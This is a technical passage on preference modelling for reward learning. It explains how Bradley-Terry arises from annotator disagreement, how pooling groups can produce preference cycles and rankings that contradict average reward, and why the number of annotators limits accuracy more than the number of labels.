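Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from disagreement between annotators alone. In their model, each annotator always makes the same choice on a given pair, based on the common reward plus a personal bias for each response. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution across annotators, a randomly chosen annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model instead.

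If groups in a population have different rewards, the overall choice probabilities form a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which is usually not a Bradley-Terry model itself. Suppose three equally large groups have the firm rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, so the pooled choices form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent.

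Pooling annotators can also produce a ranking that contradicts the average reward. If 70 percent of annotators prefer a by a reward gap of 1 and the other 30 percent prefer b by a gap of 4, together they choose a over b 51.7 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit then puts a ahead by 0.07, although the average reward favours b by 0.5. The fit matches the pooled choice probabilities exactly, so it is an error if the team wants to maximise average reward, but not if it wants to predict majorities. Mixture models could recover the separate groups, but Fang and colleagues describe them as notoriously difficult to analyse and say that the theory of individual annotator effects remains largely open.

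Disagreement also means that n overstates the evidence when a few people supply most of the labels. Suppose each annotator has their own weights, and their personal reward gaps differ from the population average by 1 in root mean square. If A annotators label equally many pairs and the gaps are small, the fit roughly averages their weights, which leaves an error of about 1/√A however many labels each provides. With 50 annotators this error is 0.14, while √(d/n) for 64 features and 10,000 labels is 0.08, so recruiting more annotators would reduce the error more than collecting more labels from the same 50.
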